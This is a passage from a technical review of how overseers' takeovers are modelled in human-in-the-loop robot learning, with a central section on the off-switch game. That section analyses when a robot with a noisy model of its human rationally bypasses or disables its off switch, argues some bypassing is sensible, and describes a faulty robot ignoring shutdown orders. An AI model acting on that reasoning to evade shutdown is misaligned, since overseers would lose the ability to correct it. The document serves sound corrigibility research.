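Suppose hovering has a margin of +3, landing +2 and crashing −2, and the prior policy chooses them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. If the spacecraft makes only one such choice, RIFT gives each behaviour a probability proportional to

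prior probability × exp(−φ/ω)

| Overseer | Takeover chance (hover, land, crash) | Landing probability with ω = 0.1 | Landing probability with ω = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | 0, 0, 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Sharp rule with 2% errors both ways | 0.02, 0.02, 0.98 | 75% | 75% |
| Probit with σ = 1 | 0.0013, 0.023, 0.977 | 71% | 0% |

Constant error rates cause no problem here because they raise the chance of a takeover equally for hovering and landing. The edge between the two remains the lowest face, although no policy on it is free of takeovers. Under the probit model, landing is slightly more likely than hovering to lead to a takeover, so the face shrinks to the hovering corner. With a small ω, the agent then gives up the task to avoid a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of a takeover.

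In theory, a very small ω is harmless under a sharp rule. Under a probit or logistic model, ω must be much larger than the differences in takeover chance among acceptable actions, but much smaller than the gap between acceptable and bad ones.

### Choosing a tolerated rate

A more direct solution is to decide how many takeovers are acceptable and allow every action that stays within that limit. If ψ is the highest takeover chance the agent may accept, the allowed region is

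probit: m ≥ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − ψ)

logistic: m ≥ s × ln((1 − ψ)/ψ)

With the same standard deviation of 1 for both errors, the smallest allowed margins are:

| Tolerated takeover chance per step | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 5.08 |

If the agent must keep the probability that the overseer takes control below 5%, the probit and logistic models allow nearly the same region. If the limit is 0.1%, a robot arm that has to pass the jar with a margin of 3.5 standard deviations of the noise is allowed to do so under the probit model but not under the logistic one. Data can rarely show which model is right.

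How long each error lasts matters even more. If one error covers a whole approach, as in the supervisor model, the agent must stay at least 1.64 above the threshold to meet a 5% tolerance per approach. If the overseer makes a new error at each of 100 steps, the same tolerance works out to 0.05% per step, and the minimum margin rises to 3.28 under the probit model or 4.18 under the logistic one.

Spurious takeovers can make the agent's limit on takeover risk impossible to meet. If the overseer takes over at 2% of steps for reasons unrelated to the margin, a 1% limit rules out every action. The agent would have to subtract that 2% and apply its limit only to the risk it can influence.

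A similar choice arises in research on learning constraints from demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes hard constraints, where the permitted cost is zero, from soft ones, where it is above zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses a soft constraint as a limit on the expected total cost of a run. Applied to takeovers, such a limit lets the agent choose how to distribute the risk across steps. A limit of 0.05 expected takeovers per run permits 100 steps with a 0.05% chance each, or one step with a 5% chance and 99 with none. A limit of 0.05% on each step would forbid the step with a 5% chance.

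The tolerance could also be estimated from how much risk of entering a dangerous state people accept when they perform a task themselves, as McPherson (2022) does in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*. The most likely limit is the largest risk taken in any demonstration, since a lower limit would rule out that demonstration. One careless moment can therefore make the estimate far too permissive, as it can for a boundary set at the lowest takeover value. In tests on simulated demonstrations in a small grid, the method had difficulty finding constraints irrelevant to the task, because avoiding the forbidden states required no change in behaviour.

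### How well RIFT withstands errors

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on a simulated spacecraft with an overseer that could take over late, miss takeovers or stop the craft for no reason. Without these errors, it followed a sharp rule based on how much worse the chosen action was than the best one. The table shows the share of landings that succeeded after training, without an overseer.

| Error in the takeovers | RLIF | RIFT |
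|---|---|---|
| 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Spurious takeover in 40% of runs | 58% | 97% |
| Spurious takeover in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| Spurious takeover in 98% of runs | 43% | 78% |
| Spurious takeover in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |
| Missed takeover at 80% of bad steps | 31% | 99% |
| Missed takeover at 99% of bad steps | 20% | 95% |

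With no errors, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62% to 66%. RLIF's results varied a lot between training runs (95% confidence intervals were often about ±20 percentage points), so the differences among its results in the table mean little.

Delay hardly affected RIFT. The prior policy already contained much of the information needed to land the spacecraft, so takeovers didn't have to coincide precisely with every mistake. However, the delay was always the same number of steps, and if the run ended before the delay was over, the takeover still came at the last step. An overseer who is sometimes prompt and sometimes distracted would be a harder test.

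Spurious takeovers were the most harmful because each one ends the run. If the overseer nearly always stops a spacecraft during its descent, it rarely gets to land. Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT's advantage as statistically significant even at extreme rates of spurious takeovers. That is true at a rate of 98%, but at 99% the two methods were practically equal.

The figures for missed takeovers look more extreme than they are because they apply to each step separately. An overseer who misses 99% of bad steps still has a 39% chance of reacting at least once in 50 consecutive bad steps, while one who has left the room can't react at all.

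The spurious and missed takeovers also had constant rates, as in the second row of the earlier table, so they did not move the lowest face. Pronovost and colleagues ran no experiments with people, and none of these tests used a probit or logistic overseer, whose takeovers become gradually more frequent as the margin shrinks. In their tests, ω could vary by a factor of 10 to 100 with little effect on performance, but the worked example suggests that the safe range might be narrower with such an overseer.

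How the agent records a takeover also matters. If it treats a takeover as the end of all future reward, it learns to avoid takeovers above all else, even when they carry no penalty. In a test with the penalty set to zero, this alone made the success rate collapse. RIFT therefore estimates the reward the robot could still have earned if the run had continued.

Pronovost and colleagues also tested RIFT with a prior they had trained only to avoid takeovers. RIFT barely improved on the prior's success rate of nearly 50%, because the prior contained no information beyond what the takeovers provided. In another test, the overseer reacted only to the spacecraft's horizontal motion, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the overseer's rule didn't cover.

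They also made the overseer so strict about vertical speed that it would have stopped the expert's own landings. RIFT still learned to land, bringing the spacecraft down more slowly than the expert or the prior policy did. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt after missing on the first.

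## Does a noisy model of the overseer make an agent less willing to leave the off switch to a human?

In all the methods so far, the overseer could take over at any time. A capable agent might be able to prevent that, for example by disabling its off switch or by acting before anyone can react. It has no reason to do this if it assumes the overseer is perfectly rational and fully informed. But an agent with a noisy model of the overseer expects some takeovers to be mistakes, so it sometimes has a reason to prevent them.

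### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this choice in a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It is considering an action with value U to the human, but it doesn't know U. The human does know U, but can't simply write it down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if the human would not |
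|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human's decision | 0 | U |

Switching off is worth zero, so the threshold is zero and the margin is U itself.

A perfectly rational human follows the sharp-threshold rule and presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and zero when it is negative, so neither of the other options can do better. If the robot thinks U could have either sign, waiting is strictly best, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good, because waiting carries no penalty in this game and might prevent a mistake.

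Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. On average, acting at once yields 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and waiting for a rational human to decide yields 0.8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then replace the sharp rule with the logistic curve, which is also the two-option Boltzmann model:

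P(human presses the switch) = 1/(1 + exp(U/β))

Here β is the noise scale. In the example, +1 and −1 are equally far from the threshold, so the human judges both correctly with the same probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)). The human lets a good action through with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so waiting yields

0.8 × p − 0.2 × (1 − p) = p − 0.2

Since acting yields 0.6, the robot waits only if p is above 0.8. That requires β to be below 1/ln 4, or about 0.72.

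| Noise scale (β) | Human is right (p) | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sharp rule) | 100% | 0.80 | wait |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.68 | wait |
| 0.72 | 80% | 0.60 | indifferent |
| 1 | 73% | 0.53 | act |
| 2 | 62% | 0.42 | act |

When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot leans toward acting, it waits only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure of its action would need a human who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human.

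The robot's choice also depends on the stakes. With β = 1, the robot in the table bypasses the switch. If the action were worth +3 or −3 instead, the same human would be right 95% of the time, and the robot would wait. This is because a logistic human, unlike one whose only errors are lapses, makes fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision.

Bypassing the switch is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good model of what it should do, and a toddler's decision to press a big red button is almost no evidence of how well the car is driving.

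They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution. The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

incentive = variance of the belief × average slope − |mean of the belief| × P(human overrules the robot)

The slope is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled its best guess at random, as lightning might. The first term is what it gains because a real human overrules it more often when it is wrong. With a probit human, both terms are easy to calculate. For an action with an expected value of 1, the incentives are:

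| Robot's uncertainty (standard deviation) | Perfect human | Human noise of 1 | Human noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.126 | −0.271 |
| 1 | +0.083 | −0.020 | −0.166 |
| 2 | +0.396 | +0.318 | +0.168 |

An engineer could therefore make a robot more willing to wait by increasing its uncertainty. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

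### Misjudging the noise

The robot has to estimate the human's noise, and it can overestimate or underestimate it. Suppose the human is right 95% of the time but the robot's estimate is 75%. The robot overrides good oversight by acting, and gets 0.6 when waiting would have yielded 0.75. Now suppose the human is right only 60% of the time but the robot's estimate is 95%. The robot waits and gets 0.4 instead of 0.6, because it defers to the human's mistakes.

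The second error looks slightly worse, but only if the robot's 80% confidence is justified. If the action is in fact harmful 80% of the time, acting yields −0.6, waiting for the 95% human yields +0.15, and waiting for the 60% human yields −0.2. Overestimating the human's noise is therefore the more dangerous mistake if the robot's beliefs about the action might be badly wrong.

A small error in fitting can change the robot's choice. In the earlier fitting example, a single slip raised the probit model's noise estimate from 1.01 to 1.34. If the robot uses those fitted curves to decide about the action worth +1 or −1, the slip lowers the value the robot places on waiting from 0.64 to 0.56, so it acts instead of waiting. If its model includes a 2% rate of spurious takeovers, the value stays at 0.64 and the robot still waits. Late takeovers could have a similar effect, since they can also raise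 the noise estimate.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (*Should Robots be Obedient?*, 2017) study a repeated version in which the human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. This robot combines the orders with its prior beliefs, so a wrong estimate of the human's noise can change what it does. The same error doesn't affect the behavior of a robot that estimates the human's values by maximum likelihood alone, because a different noise scale only rescales those estimates.

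Leaving out something the human cares about is a more serious error. A robot whose value function has no term for broken jars can't explain a takeover near a jar and may attribute it to noise. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward obedience until models of people improve. They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model can explain a single order. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This safeguard raised performance when features were missing and did not lower it in the long run when none were.

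### Which mistakes matter most

The worked example gives spurious and missed takeovers the same probability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the two probabilities differ. Its formula uses five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's accuracy in each case.

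With γ and λ again standing for the rates of spurious and missed takeovers, waiting in the example yields 0.8 × (1 − γ) − 0.2 × λ. If the human never misses a bad action, the robot waits as long as γ is below 25%. If the human never blocks a good action, the robot waits for any λ below 100%, and even when the human misses 90% of bad actions, waiting is worth 0.62, slightly more than acting. So missed takeovers alone give this robot no reason to bypass the switch, but spurious ones might. In a related result, *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an agent that learns what a human wants shuts down when it should. One of them is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

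The formula from Wängberg and colleagues multiplies the human's average accuracy by the average gain or loss. This is correct only if the human's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, though they present the formula as valid for any pattern of human error. An example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how much this matters. An assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5.

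If Alice's answer is wrong with a constant probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob stops deferring once the error rate passes about 1.2%. If her errors instead follow a logistic curve with a noise scale of 5, she is wrong about 6% of the time, but asking is still worth 40.2. Most of her mistakes are about hotels she barely likes or dislikes, so they reduce the value of asking only slightly. The five-number formula, applied to her average error rates, gives a value of only 38.8. Whether Rob leaves the decision to Alice depends on the assumed shape of the noise as well as its amount.

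Neth also points out that wanting to learn from a person is different from deferring to them. With a constant error rate of 2%, Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. The off-switch game was meant to spare engineers from having to specify human values exactly. If the human can err, though, the robot's deference depends on its prior beliefs about those values, and Neth argues that these are presumably just as hard to specify. A robot with sensible beliefs can be right to ignore an order, as in the example of the car and the toddler, but this offers no protection against a robot whose beliefs are wrong.

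### When a rational human seems to make mistakes

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete some unwanted files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

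| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But with legacy code, this rule is wrong on both versions, since it approves the −1 and refuses the +3. When the assistant sees legacy code, the human's answers are therefore worse than a coin toss, even though the human makes no errors of reasoning. The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

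If the human knows everything the assistant knows, always waiting is again an optimal policy. Giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant stops asking about one of the two types of code. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, even though the human has less control. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send more messages to the human can also reduce deference.

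In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a stage in which the human sends the robot a list of preferences between pairs of options, with probit errors, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's values. The robot then acts, does nothing or waits for the human to decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human can err, a robot without uncertainty about those values never waits. In their 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never waited, even though 30 noisy answers can't justify treating that estimate as certain. If communication is penalized, a robot without uncertainty won't wait even for a perfectly rational human, so they advise against penalizing a robot for asking.

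Another model lets the human answer "I can't tell" when the values of two options are too close. This human follows a sharp rule with an undecided range in the middle, rather than choosing probabilistically. Uncertainty is still necessary for deference, but the engineer must also decide how the robot should treat an undecided answer. A cautious robot waits only if the worst result of waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, while an optimistic one judges waiting by its best result.

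People with conflicting goals may also be unable to rank two options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person who must choose between such options will look noisy to the robot. Suppose the owner of the robot arm wants the dishes done quickly and the jar kept safe, but has no fixed way to trade one against the other. The owner might stop a fast swing on Monday and allow the same swing on Tuesday. A robot with a probit model would attribute the change to poor judgement and become less willing to wait, although the owner saw both swings clearly. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that robots should not assume that people can always rank their options.

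### Obedience that doesn't depend on the noise estimate

In the original game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference. The other two are that the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the human is sufficiently rational.

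Because these conditions can fail, some researchers want shutdown to work without them. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) analyses a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which can make it mistake a loss of 50 for a gain of 54. The faulty robot ignores orders to shut down, and no human strategy gives the game a positive expected value. If the engineers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid every situation in which the button works.

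*The Oversight Game* (2025) doesn't rely on uncertainty about human preferences either, and studies when to use limited human oversight. Benavoli and colleagues' second paper proposes giving shutdown orders lexical priority, so that no gain on the task could outweigh one. The robot would then obey regardless of what it thought of the human's judgement, even when the order was mistaken. In the worked example, always waiting for a human who is right 60% of the time yields 0.4, while acting yields 0.6.

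## Which model best predicts when real people take over?

No published study appears to have fitted sharp, probit and logistic models to the same record of human takeovers. The closest is the human study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, which tests whether people react to the robot's latest action or to its recent progress. Recent progress predicted takeovers better, but neither predicted them well.

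### Eight people supervising a robot in training

The study's eight participants already knew how to teleoperate robots. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned all three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs and about 200,000 time steps. They watched the arm from two camera angles and could take control with a 3D mouse.

To judge the arm's behaviour independently of the participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained an expert policy for each task and used its value functions. The value of the robot's latest action relative to the best one, as mentioned earlier, hardly differed between takeovers and other steps. They then measured progress over the last k steps:

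progress = V(state now) − V(state k steps ago)

Here V is how well things are expected to go from a state if the expert takes over. For every participant and task, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times.

They turned this into a progress-aware model:

P(takeover) = α if progress < δ, and β otherwise

This is a sharp threshold with a constant takeover probability on each side, the same shape as RLIF's simulated overseer. Teegavarapu and colleagues searched for the single setting of k and δ that best predicted takeovers across all participants and tasks, and found k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Since δ is negative, the value has to fall by at least 0.158 within nine steps for the robot to count as stalled. The fitted model therefore detects setbacks, but in the plotted examples people also take over when the value only levels off.

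The table gives the scores on held-out data. Precision is the share of flagged steps at which a person took over, and recall is the share of takeovers that the model flagged. F1, calculated here, is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress-aware | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 |
| Action value | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 |
| Random, at the human takeover rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.08 |

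A rule that flagged every step would have an F1 of 0.15, so the action-value model is only slightly better than using no model.

### Why every precision is low

The main reason is that takeovers are rare. The random model's precision equals the share of takeovers in the test data, so that share is 8.4%. (Participants controlled the arm for about 20% of all steps, so the test may have counted only some of those steps, such as the ones where control switched.) With takeovers at 8.4%, the progress-aware model's scores imply that it flagged 61% of takeovers and 26% of the other steps. Because the other steps are eleven times as common, most flags are false alarms. If the test data had contained as many takeovers as other steps, the model's precision would have been 70%.

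Precision falls further if only the exact step at which the person takes control counts as a takeover. Suppose the arm loses progress for ten steps and the person takes control at the tenth. A model that flags all ten steps has a precision of 10%, even though it predicted the takeover.

Randomness in when people take over also limits a model's precision. If a person takes over at a random 17.5% of the steps where the robot has lost ground, no model can exceed 17.5% precision on those steps without more information about the person. Low precision alone therefore can't show whether a model is wrong or people are unpredictable.

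### The simulated overseer changes which algorithm wins

Researchers often test learning algorithms with simulated overseers because human studies are slow. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether this affects the results. Four people supervised training with six algorithms on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs. The algorithms included HG-DAgger, RLIF, HIL-SERL and Q-OIL, the group's own method, which gives the robot a bonus for steps under human control. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated overseers. One reacted to progress, one reacted to action value, and one took over at random. All three gave equally imperfect corrections, so they differed only in when they took over.

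The ranking of the algorithms depended on the overseer model. HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers than with those based on action value, while HG-DAgger benefited from action-value takeovers. Only the progress-aware model produced the same ranking of all six algorithms as the four human overseers.

The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which for six algorithms is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank)/35

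The progress-aware overseer scored 1.0. Swapping two neighbouring algorithms would have lowered this to 0.94, and a random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly. But the match is less impressive than those odds suggest, because RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn in the time available with real people, so their relative order means little. Each algorithm's place in the human ranking also rests on just eight runs.

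The result still casts doubt on comparisons that used only one kind of simulated overseer. The MILE and EIL simulations, for example, each used an overseer that followed the method's own takeover rule. The ranking of methods in either simulation might change with an overseer who reacts to progress.

### Was the finding built in?

The paper's appendix describes participants as intervening "when they judged its behavior was unsuccessful or making insufficient progress". If the instructions used similar words, the study partly measured how well participants followed them. An overseer told to prevent damage might react to a single dangerous movement, as the owner near the glass jar would.

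The tasks also gave action value little chance to matter. The robot earned a reward only for finishing, and an action's value fell by about 1% for each extra step it caused. An action that wasted one step was therefore worth about 99% as much as the best action. Any model that uses single steps will have difficulty separating such small differences, while a model that uses nine steps can add them up. Smashing a jar would lower the action value far more in a single step. The finding is therefore better supported for slow, recoverable mistakes than for sudden, dangerous ones.

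The scoring has smaller problems too. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose k and δ on "held-out" human data, and they also call the data behind the published scores "held-out". If these are the same data, the scores are somewhat too high, though two parameters can't overfit 200,000 steps by much. Teegavarapu and colleagues don't describe a similar search for the action-value model.

Another result fits poorly with MILE's assumption that people take over when their own action would be clearly better than the one they expect from the robot. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. This may be partly because the expert's value function scores the expert's own way of doing the task more highly. A person who grasps an object from the other side could score badly even if their way works.

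### What people judge, and how noisily

A takeover model contains two separate assumptions. One is the quantity that the person compares with a threshold, such as action value or progress. The other is the shape of the curve that turns this quantity into a takeover probability. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quantity and included no probit or logistic model, so their results don't favour a step over a smooth curve. Progress would fit just as easily into a probit model:

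P(takeover) = Φ((δ − progress)/σ)

When a model is fitted to data, the assumption about which quantity triggers a takeover affects the assumption about the shape of the curve, and vice versa. If a person follows a perfectly sharp rule based on progress, but the engineer plots their takeovers against action value, the curve would be almost flat and the person would look very erratic. The noise scale absorbs everything that the chosen quantity leaves out, so finding the right quantity can matter more than choosing between curves.

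*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) fitted two models of when people take over from an automated car. In one model, the person's belief that the car could handle an incident depended on their current trust in it. In the other, that belief was fixed. The model with trust fit better, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447. Some of the variation that the simpler model treated as noise therefore came from changes in trust.

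Research on parents uses a similar idea. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied 60 parents whose four- and five-year-old children were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear. In their model, the parent estimates the child's chance of success, lowers the estimate after each failure, and takes over as soon as waiting is worth less than stepping in.

In a simplified version, suppose a parent first estimates the child's chance of success at 1/2, then lowers it to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 after successive failures. A parent who takes over when the estimate falls below 20% does so after the fourth failure. If the child's actual success rate is 30%, the chance that the parent takes over is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The parent follows a sharp rule, and all the randomness comes from the child. An observer who considered each failure separately would see the parent tolerate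 three and then take over after a fourth that looked the same.

The parents' behaviour fitted this account. They took over more when they thought the child was less capable and when the step was harder, and less when a note had presented dressing as a chance to learn. Difficulty made little difference to parents who thought their child was very capable. Versions of the model that left out beliefs about skill or differences in difficulty reproduced only part of this pattern. Shachnai and colleagues fitted the models and compared them on the same data. They also analysed the takeovers with a statistical regression, but did not test whether the regression predicted takeovers better than the sharp rule did.

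Another possibility is that people accumulate evidence over time. In an evidence accumulation model, the person keeps a running total that changes by

change in total = drift × time + random noise

In an evidence accumulation model, people add up noisy evidence over time and respond when the total reaches a boundary, after a further delay for perceiving and moving. Strong evidence makes the total grow faster on average (a higher drift), so people respond sooner. Errors persist in the total, whereas the step-by-step probit and logistic models draw a new error at every step, which is one of their main weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues' rule for late takeovers, in which costs add up until they exceed a tolerance, resembles this model without the noise.

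*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to braking, crossing and other traffic behaviour. In several comparisons, models that accumulate evidence over time explained the timing of responses better than models with a fixed delay or a threshold on current evidence. But accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds of models, and most publications did not test them on new data. The review excludes takeovers from automated cars.

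*Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 64 drivers each took over eight times when a warning tone sounded before a construction site. Half had read that the system needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and half that it needed nine, although the simulated car was the same. In the fitted model, the part of the delay not spent deciding was about a third of a second shorter for drivers who had read the worse report. Attributing the difference to this part of the delay depends on the model's design, which let the report affect nothing else. Because the tone prompted drivers to take over, the study measures when they did so, not whether they would have done so without it.

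The curve may change with the situation. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond to an automated car's suggestions. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the choice that maximized their own stated gains. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. A Boltzmann model with a larger noise scale would wrongly predict that hurried drivers become less consistent.

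Some automatic supervisors also use progress to decide when to intervene. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that a low value at one moment is a poor reason to intervene, because a robot arm often passes through low-value states while making contact or adjusting its grip. Their system intervenes when the value has failed to rise for some time. Across five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. Detecting a lack of progress is therefore useful, but Deng and colleagues did not test whether the system intervenes when a person would.

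### Takeovers of software agents

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an AI agent that operated websites for them. Each person did 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget. They took over when the agent got stuck in a loop, which resembles the lack of progress in the robot study. But they also stepped in when it chose the wrong button, when it ignored a preference they had not fully stated, and sometimes before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

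The researchers trained language models to predict at each step whether the person would take over. They used no formula for the person's decision. The test set had 251 steps, about 37 of them takeovers.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 for takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a takeover | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Never predict a takeover | 85.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 74.1% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | 68.1% | 0.286 |
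| Gemma 27B, before fine-tuning | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B, after fine-tuning | 85.3% | 0.302 |

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, which only matches the accuracy of never predicting a takeover. F1 improved much less. These models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would predict people.

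The participants fell into four groups. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Models trained on one group usually predicted that group best. However, a model trained on people who often stepped in was better at predicting the group that took over late, whose own data included only 11 takeover steps. Guo and colleagues left out people who never intervened, although an agent that must learn how much its user will tolerate needs data from them too.

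In software, users raise many of their objections after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users interrupted a coding agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. A takeover model that counted only interruptions would classify most of these objections as approval.

### A fair comparison on one record

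To compare curves, an engineer should use the same predicted quantity, data and time steps for every model. The engineer should leave out steps where the person already has control, because a takeover cannot happen then. The engineer then fits each model to some of the runs and calculates its log loss, the average of −ln(probability), on the others. A lower log loss means a higher likelihood on the held-out runs. Each run should be used entirely for fitting or entirely for testing, because neighbouring steps are so alike that splitting steps at random would leak information into the test set.

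Log loss tests probabilities, which F1 ignores. Teegavarapu and colleagues' published settings for the progress-aware model are α = 0.599 and β = 0.377, so it would take over at more than a third of steps even when progress was good. The table shows what their precision and recall imply about log loss, if takeovers made up 8.4% of the test steps:

| Predicted takeover probability | Average log loss |
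|---|---|
| 8.4% at every step | 0.288 |
| 11.4% if the action-value model flags the step, 6.9% if not | 0.285 |
| 17.5% if the progress-aware model flags the step, 4.6% if not | 0.268 |
| 59.9% if the progress-aware model flags the step, 37.7% if not | 0.597 |

The first three rows use the actual frequencies in the test data, so they are best cases. Progress predicts takeovers better than action value, but the improvement over a constant guess is modest. With the published probabilities, the same model does far worse than the constant guess. Those probabilities may still be suitable for simulating an overseer, but they aren't estimates of how often these people took over.

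A calibration curve shows where a model goes wrong. The engineer groups the held-out steps by margin and compares the predicted takeover rate in each group with the observed one. The invented record below has 100 steps at each margin. The first model is a sharp rule with a 9.5% error rate on each side of the threshold, because its loss would be infinite without error rates.

| Margin | Observed | Sharp rule with errors | Probit (σ = 1) | Logistic (s = 0.551) |
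|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 96% | 90.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| −1 | 85% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| +1 | 15% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| +2 | 4% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Total log loss | | 125.6 | 119.3 | 118.9 |

The sharp rule predicts too few takeovers just above the threshold and too many further away, which suggests that the true curve is gradual. The probit model makes this record about 500 times as probable as the sharp rule does. The probit and logistic models fit almost equally well. If the probit model were true, it would take about 4,800 independent steps at these margins to favour it over the best-fitting logistic model by 20 to 1. Neighbouring steps in a run are far from independent, so many more steps would be needed in practice.

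Sharp and noisy models need to be fitted to each person separately before they are compared. Otherwise the noisy model can fit better just because people have different thresholds. Differences between people can be large. In Sheng and colleagues' study, 73% of the variation in how risky a drive felt was between drivers, and Jiang and colleagues found a gap between novices and more experienced users.

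Many people, like the group with 11 takeover steps, will take over too rarely for a separate fit. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each person their own threshold and noise scale but assumes these come from a common distribution, so someone with few takeovers gets estimates close to the group average.

The test should also include people and robots that the model has not seen. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends holding out participants as well as the policies that decide when a car's assistant speaks or acts. The same applies to a robot's policy, because a takeover model fitted while the robot's arm was dropping things may fail once the arm has learned to hold them and makes other mistakes.
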